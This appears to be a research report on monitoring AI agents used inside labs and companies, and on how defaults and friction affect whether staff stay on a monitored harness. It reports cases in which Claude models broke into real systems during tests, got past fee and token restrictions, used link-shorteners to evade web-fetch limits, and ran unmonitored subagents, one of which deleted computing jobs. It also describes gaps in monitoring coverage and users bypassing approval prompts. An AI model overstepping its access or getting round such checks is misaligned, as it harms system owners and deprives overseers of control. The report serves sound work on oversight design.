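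This provision doesn't require labs to report how many sessions their monitoring covers. A lab could submit a summary in which it describes the risk as low, citing good monitoring, and leave that number out. The summary goes to a state office, so the provision doesn't by itself make anything public.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a section on independent evaluators that requires companies that sign the code to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Those evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. A lab could meet this requirement without disclosing how much of its own staff's agent use it records.

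Illinois's SB 315 may come closer, since it requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. If a developer's published safety framework made a promise about monitoring internal agents, an auditor would have grounds to ask for the numbers behind it, but that would depend on what the developer had chosen to promise.

### What Anthropic found late

Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show how long a harmful session can go unnoticed. At the end of July, the company reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had connected them to it by mistake. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

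That search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across another set with internet access and found a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations, training runs and subagent logs. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe.

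On October 9, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), this time from internal use as well as tests. It considers them much less serious than the earlier ones. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

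*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company had already added a classifier to its test environments after the July incidents. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The drawback of cutting web access is that some tests need the live internet to be realistic.

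Anthropic admits that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The break-ins happened in authorised tests, so the gap arose without anyone avoiding the monitored harness. The same is true of the OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The best-documented gaps at labs come from company decisions about what to monitor. They are little help in estimating how often lab staff choose an unmonitored agent themselves, and no lab appears to have published that figure.

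### The argument for recording all internal use

Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, which was possible only because someone had kept the transcript. This is the strongest practical argument for recording all internal agent use, including sessions nobody plans to review. Running the most capable monitors on all traffic is very expensive, so labs run them on a sample. Keeping full records lets a company decide what else to read later, once it knows what to look for.

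Without a monitoring record, a company may never find out what happened. Anthropic's August risk report describes how old instructions led an agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off. Monitoring didn't cover the subagents, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the subagents from the deletion. It believes the subagent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

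Recording everything also means a lab has to guess less about which work is dangerous. Anthropic's monitoring skips steps that involve no tool call because it assumes these can't do harm directly. Mowshowitz objects that a model could use such a step to plan something or to persuade the user, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review. His objection seems right, and it is easy to accept if the lab keeps the text anyway. METR's work inside Anthropic also supports recording ordinary work. METR believes the monitors would have caught its researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the tests.

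Anthropic has made a version of this a goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activity in one place and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying conduct by people and models. It aims to finish before its models can automate AI research to a degree set out in its safety policy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing all the safeguards it has planned for that point.

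Besides costing money to store, a central archive of a lab's agent sessions would contain many of the lab's research secrets, so it would be an attractive target for thieves. It would also record a great deal about the staff, which raises privacy questions that a log of model behaviour alone would not. An archive also doesn't prevent incidents by itself. A lab that recorded every session but searched them only after an incident would still have discovered the January break-in months late.

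To record all agent activity, labs also need to capture agents running in unusual harnesses, and their control of the model servers can help. Anthropic is building controls on its internal servers to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those it introduced after the July incidents. A researcher who wrote a quick script without thinking about monitoring could then get the protections anyway. Someone who needed to turn them off for an experiment would presumably have to ask, and the lab could record who asked, for which model and until when.

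## How strongly defaults shape what employees use

A lab can apply protections on its own model servers whichever harness a researcher opens. Most companies don't run the models their staff use, so they depend more on which agent people open. The easiest way to influence that choice is to make the monitored harness the default by installing it, filling in the sign-in details and paying for it. Psychologists and economists have measured the effect of defaults many times, but mostly in retirement saving, health, shopping and energy use. A few recent studies look at how developers choose among AI tools, but none is an experiment on defaults.

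### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways a default can work, which it calls ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease is the effort people save by leaving things as they are. The new engineer whose laptop came with the monitored harness has to install any other agent she wants and find someone to pay for it. This effect should be stronger when switching is harder, although a default that nobody can practically leave is close to a mandate. Chile, for example, made it harder to opt out of organ donation. People could once do so by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

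Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The engineer may assume that the security team has vetted the agent and that her colleagues use it. Endorsement depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever set them. If staff think the company picked the harness mainly to watch them, finding it on their laptops may lead them to look for a different one.

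Endowment is the tendency to treat the default as the status quo and to judge alternatives by what one would lose. After a few months with the company's default agent, an engineer has saved instructions and habits that wouldn't carry over to another agent. But for an engineer who arrives with a favourite agent from her last job, that agent is already the status quo.

### Automatic enrolment in retirement plans

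*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after the introduction of automatic enrolment in a 401(k), a type of American workplace retirement account. Earlier hires had to sign up, while later hires were enrolled unless they opted out. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new hires. Many employers have since copied this default.

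Many of the new participants also kept the employer's default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. Some of these employees saved too little to receive their employer's full matching contribution. A company that installs a mediocre agent could likewise keep some employees from finding a better one.

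Comparing people hired at different times can mislead if something else changed between the two groups. However, *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research that includes a randomised experiment at an Afghan mobile phone company. Two months after the company randomly assigned employees a default contribution of either 5% or zero, 68% of those with the 5% default were saving, against 28% of those with the zero default. This effect is very large, and chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it.

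The gap tends to narrow with time, as employees who have to sign up get round to it. The review gives participation at several employers soon after hiring and again later:

| Employer | Soon after hiring, opt-in and automatic | Later, opt-in and automatic |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical company | 59% and 94% at 3 months | 75% and 97% at 24 months |
| Office equipment company | 26% and 93% at 6 months | 65% and 99% at 36 months |
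| US Army, civilian staff | 45% and 91% at 1–6 months | 76% and 94% at 49–53 months |

The gap fell from 67 percentage points to 34 at the office equipment company and from 46 to 18 at the Army. If a company installed the harness on new laptops and measured its use a month later, it could easily overestimate how much the installation would affect use two years later.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much more employees saved after nine firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The policies appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income when the study extrapolated from the first year and assumed, as earlier research suggested, that 85% of employees would accept the yearly increases. The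 estimate fell to 0.6% when the study accounted for what employees did over the longer run.

Some of the causes of that shortfall are specific to pensions. Employees often leave a firm before they have full rights to its matching contributions, and they cash out 42% of their balances when they leave. The other causes are more relevant to software. Employees without automatic enrolment raised their own contributions faster, and many people with automatic increases opted out of them.

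In a wider sample of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date it was due. Acceptance was 36% on the second date and 29% on the third, even though Choi and colleagues counted people who had opted out earlier and come back. Among customers of Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance was 60% to 63%. Choi and colleagues suspect that the employees in their sample noticed the dates more than Vanguard's customers did. If so, when a company draws attention to the monitored harness by removing a feature or announcing a new kind of recording, it should expect to lose some users, including people who had been happy with it.

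### A default most employees left

Beshears and colleagues also studied a British firm where the default was much less attractive. People hired between July 2006 and June 2007 paid 12% of their income into a pension by default. The firm added nothing to the first 12% but fully matched the next 6%. It probably made sense for most employees to pay in either less or more than 12%.

After a year, only 25% of employees in the British study were still at the default rate. In earlier studies of plans with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% of employees were still at that rate after roughly similar periods. The British study had no group that had to opt in, so it can't show how much the default changed saving overall. But it shows that most employees will leave a default that suits them badly.

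The same employees were far less likely to change their investments. During that year 66% kept the default investments, though most of that group had changed their contribution rate. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to invest it. The default investments may also have been close to what many of them needed.

Lower-paid employees were more likely to stay at 12%. Employees at the default earned about a third less than the researchers would have predicted from other employees' rates and salaries. Beshears and colleagues think procrastination or a lack of financial expertise explains at least part of this, because lower-paid employees who chose their own rate tended to choose one further from 12%.

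### The average over many kinds of default

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in choices, involving 73,675 people. They measured the size of each effect with Cohen's d. For an amount such as a donation, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average d was 0.68, so if donations had a standard deviation of £10, a default of that strength would raise the average donation by £6.80.

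For yes-or-no choices, they calculated d from the share of people choosing the option in each group:

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

Here p₁ is the share when people have to opt out and p₀ the share when they have to opt in. With a d of 0.68, making an option the default raises its share from 50% to 81%, or from 10% to 38%. The average change in the yes-or-no studies was 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 comparisons, no clear effect in ten, and a clear negative effect in two. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people care less about which product they buy than about environmental choices, but they had no data on how strongly participants felt.

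They also asked two trained coders to rate how much each study's design involved ease, endorsement and endowment. Each extra point on the 0-to-2 endorsement scale went with a d about 0.32 higher. Studies that involved endowment had a d about 0.31 higher than those that didn't, although this result weakened under a stricter analysis. Ease made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, so effort may still matter. The ratings were also rough guesses about what participants had felt.

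*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* classifies defaults as a way of changing effort and reports an average effect size of d = 0.58. That average is based on only 14 results, and its plausible values range from 0.17 to 1.00.

Jachimowicz and colleagues attributed 92% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, even after allowing for the type of choice and the coders' ratings. So a company can't add 27 points to its current coverage and expect the estimate to be roughly right.

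### How much publication bias inflates the figures

An average of published studies will be too high if researchers publish the experiments that worked and drop the ones that didn't. Economists and psychologists argued about this in 2022 after *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. Defaults are one kind of nudge. The paper first reported an average effect size (d) of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and the average for defaults was higher, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias but considered it moderate.

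*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate how many unfavourable results are missing. The average effect of all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group that includes defaults, which Mertens and colleagues call "decision structure", it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for this group was almost evenly balanced between an average effect and none. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The group also includes other ways of arranging options, so neither 0.12 nor 0.23 is an estimate for defaults alone.

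A second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), applied three other corrections and got similar averages, between −0.01 and 0.08. It differed from the first letter on defaults, which it named as one of the few exceptions to the claim in its title. It based this exception on the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence about defaults.

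When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own studies for bias, one test suggested that the missing results were, if anything, large positive ones, and that including them would raise the average d to 0.80. They warned that such tests can be unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did. *Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) suggests that large effects might be missing because researchers don't bother to test defaults whose effects everyone already expects.

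Simmons and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that the dispute is about the average effect of very different interventions. One "nudge" in the data gave cafeteria customers 50% more pasta, and they ate far more of it. Another moved vegetarian dishes into their own section of a menu. Averaging the two reveals very little about either, even after correcting for bias. They also find it implausible that the true average is zero, because many nudges would have to backfire badly enough to cancel out the ones that clearly work.

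Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the published results are positive. Models that put the true average near zero assume that effects are spread symmetrically around it, which implies many negative effects that nobody published. Replication Index calculates that even in Maier and colleagues' model, the effects in the expected direction average 0.26. But the positive half of any spread-out set of effects has a positive average, and a company choosing a default can't know beforehand that its effect will fall in that half.

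The criticism also applies to behavioural research in general. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar measures. Correcting for bias reduced the average effect from 0.17 to 0.06. Defaults still have better support than most nudges, partly because the effects in the pension studies are so large and recur at different employers. But the average of 27 percentage points is probably too high a forecast for a new setting.

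### The thermostats at the OECD

Setting an office thermostat is more like choosing an agent than joining a pension plan is, because employees can change the setting whenever they like and feel the result the same day. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised experiment in an OECD office building. They changed the default temperature on thermostats during the winter heating season and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks.

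Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by an average of 0.38°C, so employees undid much of the change but not all of it. The researchers attributed 65% of the 0.38°C drop, or about 0.25°C, to office occupants' behaviour. Their analysis also accounted for the highest setting the thermostats allowed.

Unexpectedly, lowering the default by 1° reduced the temperatures employees chose more than lowering it by 2° did. This is probably because people put up with a slightly cool office but adjust the thermostat in a cold one, and then choose the temperature they want. The default also had less effect on employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment. According to the OECD's summary of *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, the pattern did not differ between shared and single offices.

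*Nudgeable, to a degree*, a study of thermostat defaults in university residences, attributes the defaults' effect mainly to the effort of repeatedly changing the temperature, along with concern for other people's comfort and confusion about how the thermostats worked. Some residents kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it. Resetting the thermostats to the default every week cut energy use and costs by about another 9%.

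OpenAI's Codex restores a company's managed defaults at every launch, which could keep many sessions within the company's preferred settings. But an engineer who finds the reset irritating enough may switch to an agent without it.

### Whether developers would keep a default agent

Developers reconsider their choice more often than pension savers do. An engineer may open an agent twenty times a day, and she soon notices if it is slow or makes mistakes. Suppose that each working day, an engineer on the company's default agent has a 1% chance of switching to another, and an engineer on another agent has a 2% chance of switching to the default. In the long run, two thirds of engineers will be using the default, whichever agent they started with. After 100 working days, the effect of the starting agent will have shrunk to about 5% of its original size (0.97¹⁰⁰). If both chances are a tenth as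 large, 74% of the effect will remain.

On these assumptions, installing the harness on a new laptop has a lasting effect only if people seldom think about switching. Things the company keeps doing, such as paying for the harness and updating it, change the daily chances of switching, so their effect doesn't wear off.

The little evidence on developers suggests that many override defaults. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, only 27% of developers said they usually used the tool's default model. Most chose a model based on the task's difficulty, and 41% used different models at different stages of work. Switching models is easier than switching harnesses, and doing so inside a monitored harness doesn't reduce coverage, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether developers would leave a monitored harness. But it shows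 that these developers have preferences about AI tools and act on them. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect their use, so a generous company budget looks like a strong reason to stay with the monitored harness.

Some Microsoft engineers reported changing which agent they used. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Developers praised both, but several said they moved towards Copilot CLI after a workshop, and one had stopped using Claude Code altogether. Engineers completed 24.9% more code changes in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without either tool, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the difference may come from who used which tool and for what. The workshop wasn't a default, but the engineers'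 accounts suggest that a good demonstration can lead employees away from a default agent, or towards it if the company demonstrates its own harness.

Developers also get attached to what they know. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) lists a preference for familiar tools and approaches among the biases it found. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that the ideal controls experienced developers designed looked much like those in existing tools. It concludes that moving developers to a different set-up might be hard even if the new one were better. Both findings suggest that developers who learn to use agents on a default agent will keep using it, and that a company which introduces its harness late will have to overcome its staff's attachment to whatever they already use.

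The British pension plan is the most useful basis for a prediction, because the same employees abandoned the default contribution rate but kept the default investments. Engineers' choice of agent resembles the contribution rate, since they know what they want and feel the effects of a bad default. Where the session records go is more like the choice of investments, which few employees had a firm view on. An engineer who is content with the harness will probably leave its telemetry on, even where she could turn it off.

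Security research offers some support for this. *SoK* (2024), a review of work on secure defaults, reports that software developers tend to use the security features their provider supplies by default. It also warns that most claims in this literature about how people treat defaults lack robust evidence, and it cites one study in which people frequently changed the default settings of wireless networks. The comparison with pension investments also wouldn't hold for an engineer who objects to being recorded, because she has a strong preference about telemetry.

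The thermostat results suggest that the quality of the harness matters more than how firmly the company sets the default. An engineer may accept an agent slightly worse than her favourite, but a much worse one will prompt her to look for an alternative, and she may then leave the default for good. Engineers who constantly adjust their tools will be the hardest to keep on the default, as the frequent adjusters at the OECD were. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review covering research on nudging, similarly reports that how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option.

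The pension studies are a better guide to how staff with no agent and no strong opinion will behave. Going by those studies, most of these staff will use what they are given. This group probably includes new graduates and many people outside engineering. A preinstalled harness will probably have little lasting effect on experienced engineers who have a favourite agent, unless it is about as good as that agent.

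That split affects how much harm the company can catch. At the British firm, higher earners were more likely to leave the default. If senior engineers do the same, the people who leave will often have more access to sensitive systems than those who stay. Suppose half of all sessions run on the harness, and sessions on and off it are equally likely to be harmful. Suppose a default then raises coverage to 77%, but the sessions still off the harness are now three times as likely to be harmful as those on it. By the formula given earlier, the 27-point gain in coverage would raise the share of harmful sessions that run on the harness by only three points, from 50% to 53%.

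### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomised which AI tool employees get by default. The closest comparison in software may come from GitHub, where millions of developers store code. Its Dependabot tool proposes updates to the outside code that a project relies on. Projects can set a "cooldown" to make Dependabot wait before proposing a newly released version. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) found that projects that adopted cooldowns early most often chose seven days. GitHub later made three days the default for ordinary updates and let projects change it or opt out.

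Nobody has yet reported how many projects kept the three-day default, changed the number of days or opted out. The Dependabot study recommends measuring each separately. These figures would show how developers treat a default in a tool they already use, but they would be less informative about whether developers keep the tool. There may also be no good comparison group, because GitHub introduced the default for everyone. Data on GitHub's two-factor sign-in requirement can't substitute for these figures, because that requirement is a mandate rather than a default.

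A large company could run the experiment on its own staff fairly cheaply by installing the monitored harness on a random half of new laptops and offering it on request to everyone else, with the same budget for both groups. Assuming a baseline of around half of staff using the harness, the usual rule of thumb gives a sample of about 55 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 27 percentage points, and about 400 per group for a difference of 10 points.

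Jachimowicz and colleagues also recommend including a group that must make an active choice. A company would learn from this group which agent people want when there is no default. It would need to follow all the groups for at least several months, given how much the pension gaps shrank. It would also need to look for ad hoc agents as well as count sessions on the harness, because otherwise an engineer who opened the harness once a week and did everything else in a personal account would count as a success.

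## What extra steps and delays cost developers

Engineers can leave the company's default agent whenever they like, and they are more likely to do so if it keeps slowing them down. Friction is the time and effort that a tool or rule adds to its user's work, along with any features the user loses. Nobody appears to have measured how much friction makes employees switch from a monitored agent to an ad hoc one. The nearest evidence comes from interviews about security rules, from bug-finding tools at Facebook and Google, and from Anthropic's figures on approval prompts in Claude Code. Only Anthropic's figures concern agents, and Anthropic sells Claude Code.

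### What a monitored harness can cost its users

Checks that run before an action make the agent wait. An automated check is usually quick, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the delay matters enough for the company to let edits to files inside the project skip its classifier. An approval prompt can cause a much longer delay, because the agent stops until somebody answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a developer can't start a large task and walk away if every file change and command triggers a prompt. If the agent first asks for approval two minutes into an hour-long task, a developer who has gone to lunch will come back to find almost nothing done.

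A failure in a protective layer can also stop the agent from working. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent from the real one. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. A harness that shuts down when it can't reach the company's gateway carries a similar risk.

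Company accounts may get new features later than personal ones. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that auto mode required an administrator's approval and excluded older models and third-party platforms, so a company that had approved only older models could not use it. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode was now the default for personal and Team plans. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude through other firms' clouds, because Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review it. Until an administrator acted, an engineer with a personal subscription got fewer interruptions by default than a colleague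 on one of these company accounts.

Spending limits can be worse than a delay, because an engineer who reaches her cap mid-afternoon can't use the company's agent until the limit resets or someone raises it.

Recording by itself adds almost no extra steps or delays, because the harness can copy events to a server while the agent works. Most of them come from controls that companies introduce along with the recording. A company can often loosen those controls and still keep its records.

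### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They found that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, including those they only expect. An employee will tolerate only a limited total burden. University College London's *Human-centred security policy* advises companies to manage that tolerance like any other finite resource.

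The burden of unrelated rules adds up. Examples in Sasse's slides in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* include 30 minutes a day spent logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. An employee who already puts up with that may have no patience left for an agent that asks permission to run a test, even if she would have accepted the prompts on their own. The team that runs the harness could therefore gain some goodwill by persuading the security department to drop a pointless password rule.

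Sasse also reports that the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden a company can measure. She lists effort, delays, failures, having to start again, and the risk of a penalty as parts of that burden. Thirty seconds may feel much longer to an engineer in the middle of a hard problem than to one fetching coffee, so average waiting times can be misleading.

Employees who run out of tolerance for the rules find ways round them. Some use devices that jiggle the mouse so the screen never locks, and some decline a company laptop. In later interviews with about 100 employees at each of two large organisations, the London researchers found that staff devised their own security practices when the official ones were unworkable. The researchers called this "shadow security". An engineer with an ad hoc agent might likewise take sensible precautions, such as keeping it away from customer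 data, but the company can't review what she did.

Ignoring a security rule can also be a reasonable choice for the person who does it. Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons* describes security researcher Herley's argument that few people fall victim to an attack, while following security advice takes time and reduces productivity. The argument applies even more strongly to an employee, who has to put up with the delays while her employer bears most of the damage from a leaked company password.

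The compliance budget explains why a minor new rule can provoke a strong reaction, but nobody has measured it. Seventeen interviews about passwords, encryption and similar topics can't show how much friction an engineer will accept from an agent.

### When leaving pays

A simple model treats the decision as a comparison of time. Leaving the monitored harness pays when

time lost per session × number of sessions > set-up time + expected cost of being caught

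The set-up time is the time it takes to set up the other agent. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the penalty, measured in hours of the employee's time.

Suppose the harness wastes 30 seconds in each of an engineer's 40 daily sessions. She loses 20 minutes a day, so a two-hour set-up repays itself in six working days if she expects no penalty. Changing one number at a time gives quite different results:

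| Invented case | Time lost per day | Working days until leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds in each of 40 sessions, two-hour set-up, no penalty | 20 minutes | 6 |
| Only 5 seconds lost per session | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 36 |
| Only 4 sessions a day | 2 minutes | 60 |
| Set-up takes 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Half a day |
| 5% chance of a penalty as bad as losing 40 hours | 20 minutes | 12 |

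Ten minutes is probably the most realistic set-up time for someone who only has to sign in to a personal account. Even a more complicated set-up takes less work once one engineer on a team has written a script for it and shared it.

Heavy users have the most to gain from leaving the harness, so coverage can fall sharply even when few people leave. For example, if a department has 20 engineers who each run 40 sessions a day and 80 other employees who each run four, losing only the engineers would keep 80% of staff on the harness but reduce coverage to 29% of sessions (320 of 1,120).

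The time a monitored harness saves developers has to be subtracted from the time they lose to its checks. An ad hoc agent has drawbacks too, such as a subscription the engineer pays for herself and files she has to copy across by hand. If the monitored harness can search the company's documents and the ad hoc agent can't, the harness may save her more time than its checks take. She then has no reason to switch, even if the ad hoc agent is otherwise quicker.

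People don't actually do this calculation, and the pension studies suggest that many would stay long after leaving had become worthwhile. Others would leave too early, after one frustrating morning. The model is most useful for comparing changes a company might make. In the first case, cutting the delay from 30 seconds to 5 postpones the break-even point more than the 5% chance of a penalty does.

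### Where checks sit in developers' work

Facebook and Google have both had to persuade engineers to act on reports they could easily ignore. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes Infer, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. At first, the Infer team ran it every night on the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app. They checked the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

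The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review, when colleagues check a change before it goes in. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before. The team explained that a report about other code forced developers to switch from one problem to another, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the code in question. The team aimed for Infer to finish in 15 to 20 minutes on average, because a comment that took an hour or more could arrive too late.

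This test didn't isolate the effect of timing, because the nightly list could include old errors in code the assigned developer had never worked on, while the review comments normally covered errors the change had just introduced. The first group of issues was also small. Still, the jump from almost nothing to 70% is too large to put down to chance, and it didn't require developers to be more diligent.

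Google's experience shows that good timing isn't enough if developers don't trust a check. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get engineers to use a bug finder called FindBugs. Few looked at a dashboard of nightly results. During a company-wide week of bug fixing in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640 of them. Google then showed the warnings in code review, as Facebook later did with Infer, but stopped in 2011. False alarms had made engineers lose confidence in the tool, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different results.

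The more often developers find a check useful, the more Google now lets it interrupt them. A check can stop code from compiling only if it never blocks correct code and the problem is easy to fix. Less certain checks appear as comments in code review, and Google accepts that developers may see no reason to act on up to 10% of them. Anyone in the review can click "Not useful", and if too many do, Google switches the check off until its author improves it. Engineers also mind a check less when it comes with a fix. Of those who received a ready-made fix for existing code, 57% were happy to have it and 2% objected.

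A company could run its agent checks the same way. Engineers could mark a blocked action as a mistake, and if a check made too many mistakes, the company could stop it from blocking actions but still have it flag them for later review.

Sadowski and colleagues also mention that requiring a particular code editor at Google is "a non-starter". Google standardises nearly all its other developer tools, so it can put checks in the build system and in code review and let people write code in whatever editor they like. An agent harness resembles an editor in that some engineers spend all day in it, so Google's experience counts somewhat in favour of allowing several harnesses behind one gateway. However, code review can't replace the session record, because it covers only the finished code and won't show that the agent sent a password somewhere while writing it.

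Neither company studied whether extra steps and delays drive people to unapproved tools. A Google engineer could ignore the dashboard but couldn't easily avoid the build system. An engineer who dislikes her agent, however, may be able to switch to another one easily.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were tiring of the approval prompts and giving them less attention. Users approved about 93% of them, rising to 97% by August 2026. A careful user would also approve most prompts, since most commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, so they evidently do object when a question seems worth reading.

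Anthropic tested how much protection the prompts provide by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. At one point in each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers with a live product to protect might do better. Even if those engineers refused three times as often, they would approve most of the dangerous commands.

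Many users have found ways to see fewer prompts. The news site The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic finds that experienced users do this roughly twice as often, though they also interrupt the agent more. By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal program had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that its engineers were getting tired of prompts and that this was pushing them towards bypassing the checks.

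This is the clearest published evidence that friction makes people evade controls on agents. However, these users turned off the prompts and stayed in Claude Code, where a company can still record what the agent does. If the company locks the prompts on, engineers can avoid them only by switching to a different agent, and the company can then lose the session record as well as the engineers' attention.

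Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, which *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes. The agent can change files in the project folder and reach approved servers without asking permission, and asks only when it needs something outside those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

Suppose an engineer gets 100 prompts a day and each takes her ten seconds. She loses almost 17 minutes a day, so if she spent two hours setting up another agent to avoid the prompts, she would recover that time in a little over seven working days. With 84% fewer prompts, she would lose less than three minutes a day, and recovering the two hours would take 45 working days. However, Anthropic calls the sandbox "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs wider access breaks the isolation. If a central team did this work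 once for everyone, individual engineers wouldn't have to.

Auto mode removes more prompts but makes some mistakes. A fast filter checks each action first, and the model reasons at length only about actions the filter flags. In tests before launch, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The two stages also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. After a false alarm, Claude usually retries once without involving a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

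Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Keen users may have adopted it first, so auto mode probably accounts for less than the full 25%. But a company that adds it to its monitored harness would still give engineers something they want, along with a better check than most of them provided by hand.

### Reviewing afterwards instead of blocking

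Review after the fact barely affects engineers because the agent never waits for it, and reviewers handle the false alarms. If a company used Anthropic's fast filter alone to block actions, about 99% of sessions with 50 harmless checked actions would have at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. Even the full two-stage check would interrupt about 18% of these sessions. If the company used the fast filter only to mark transcripts for later reading, engineers wouldn't notice its mistakes.

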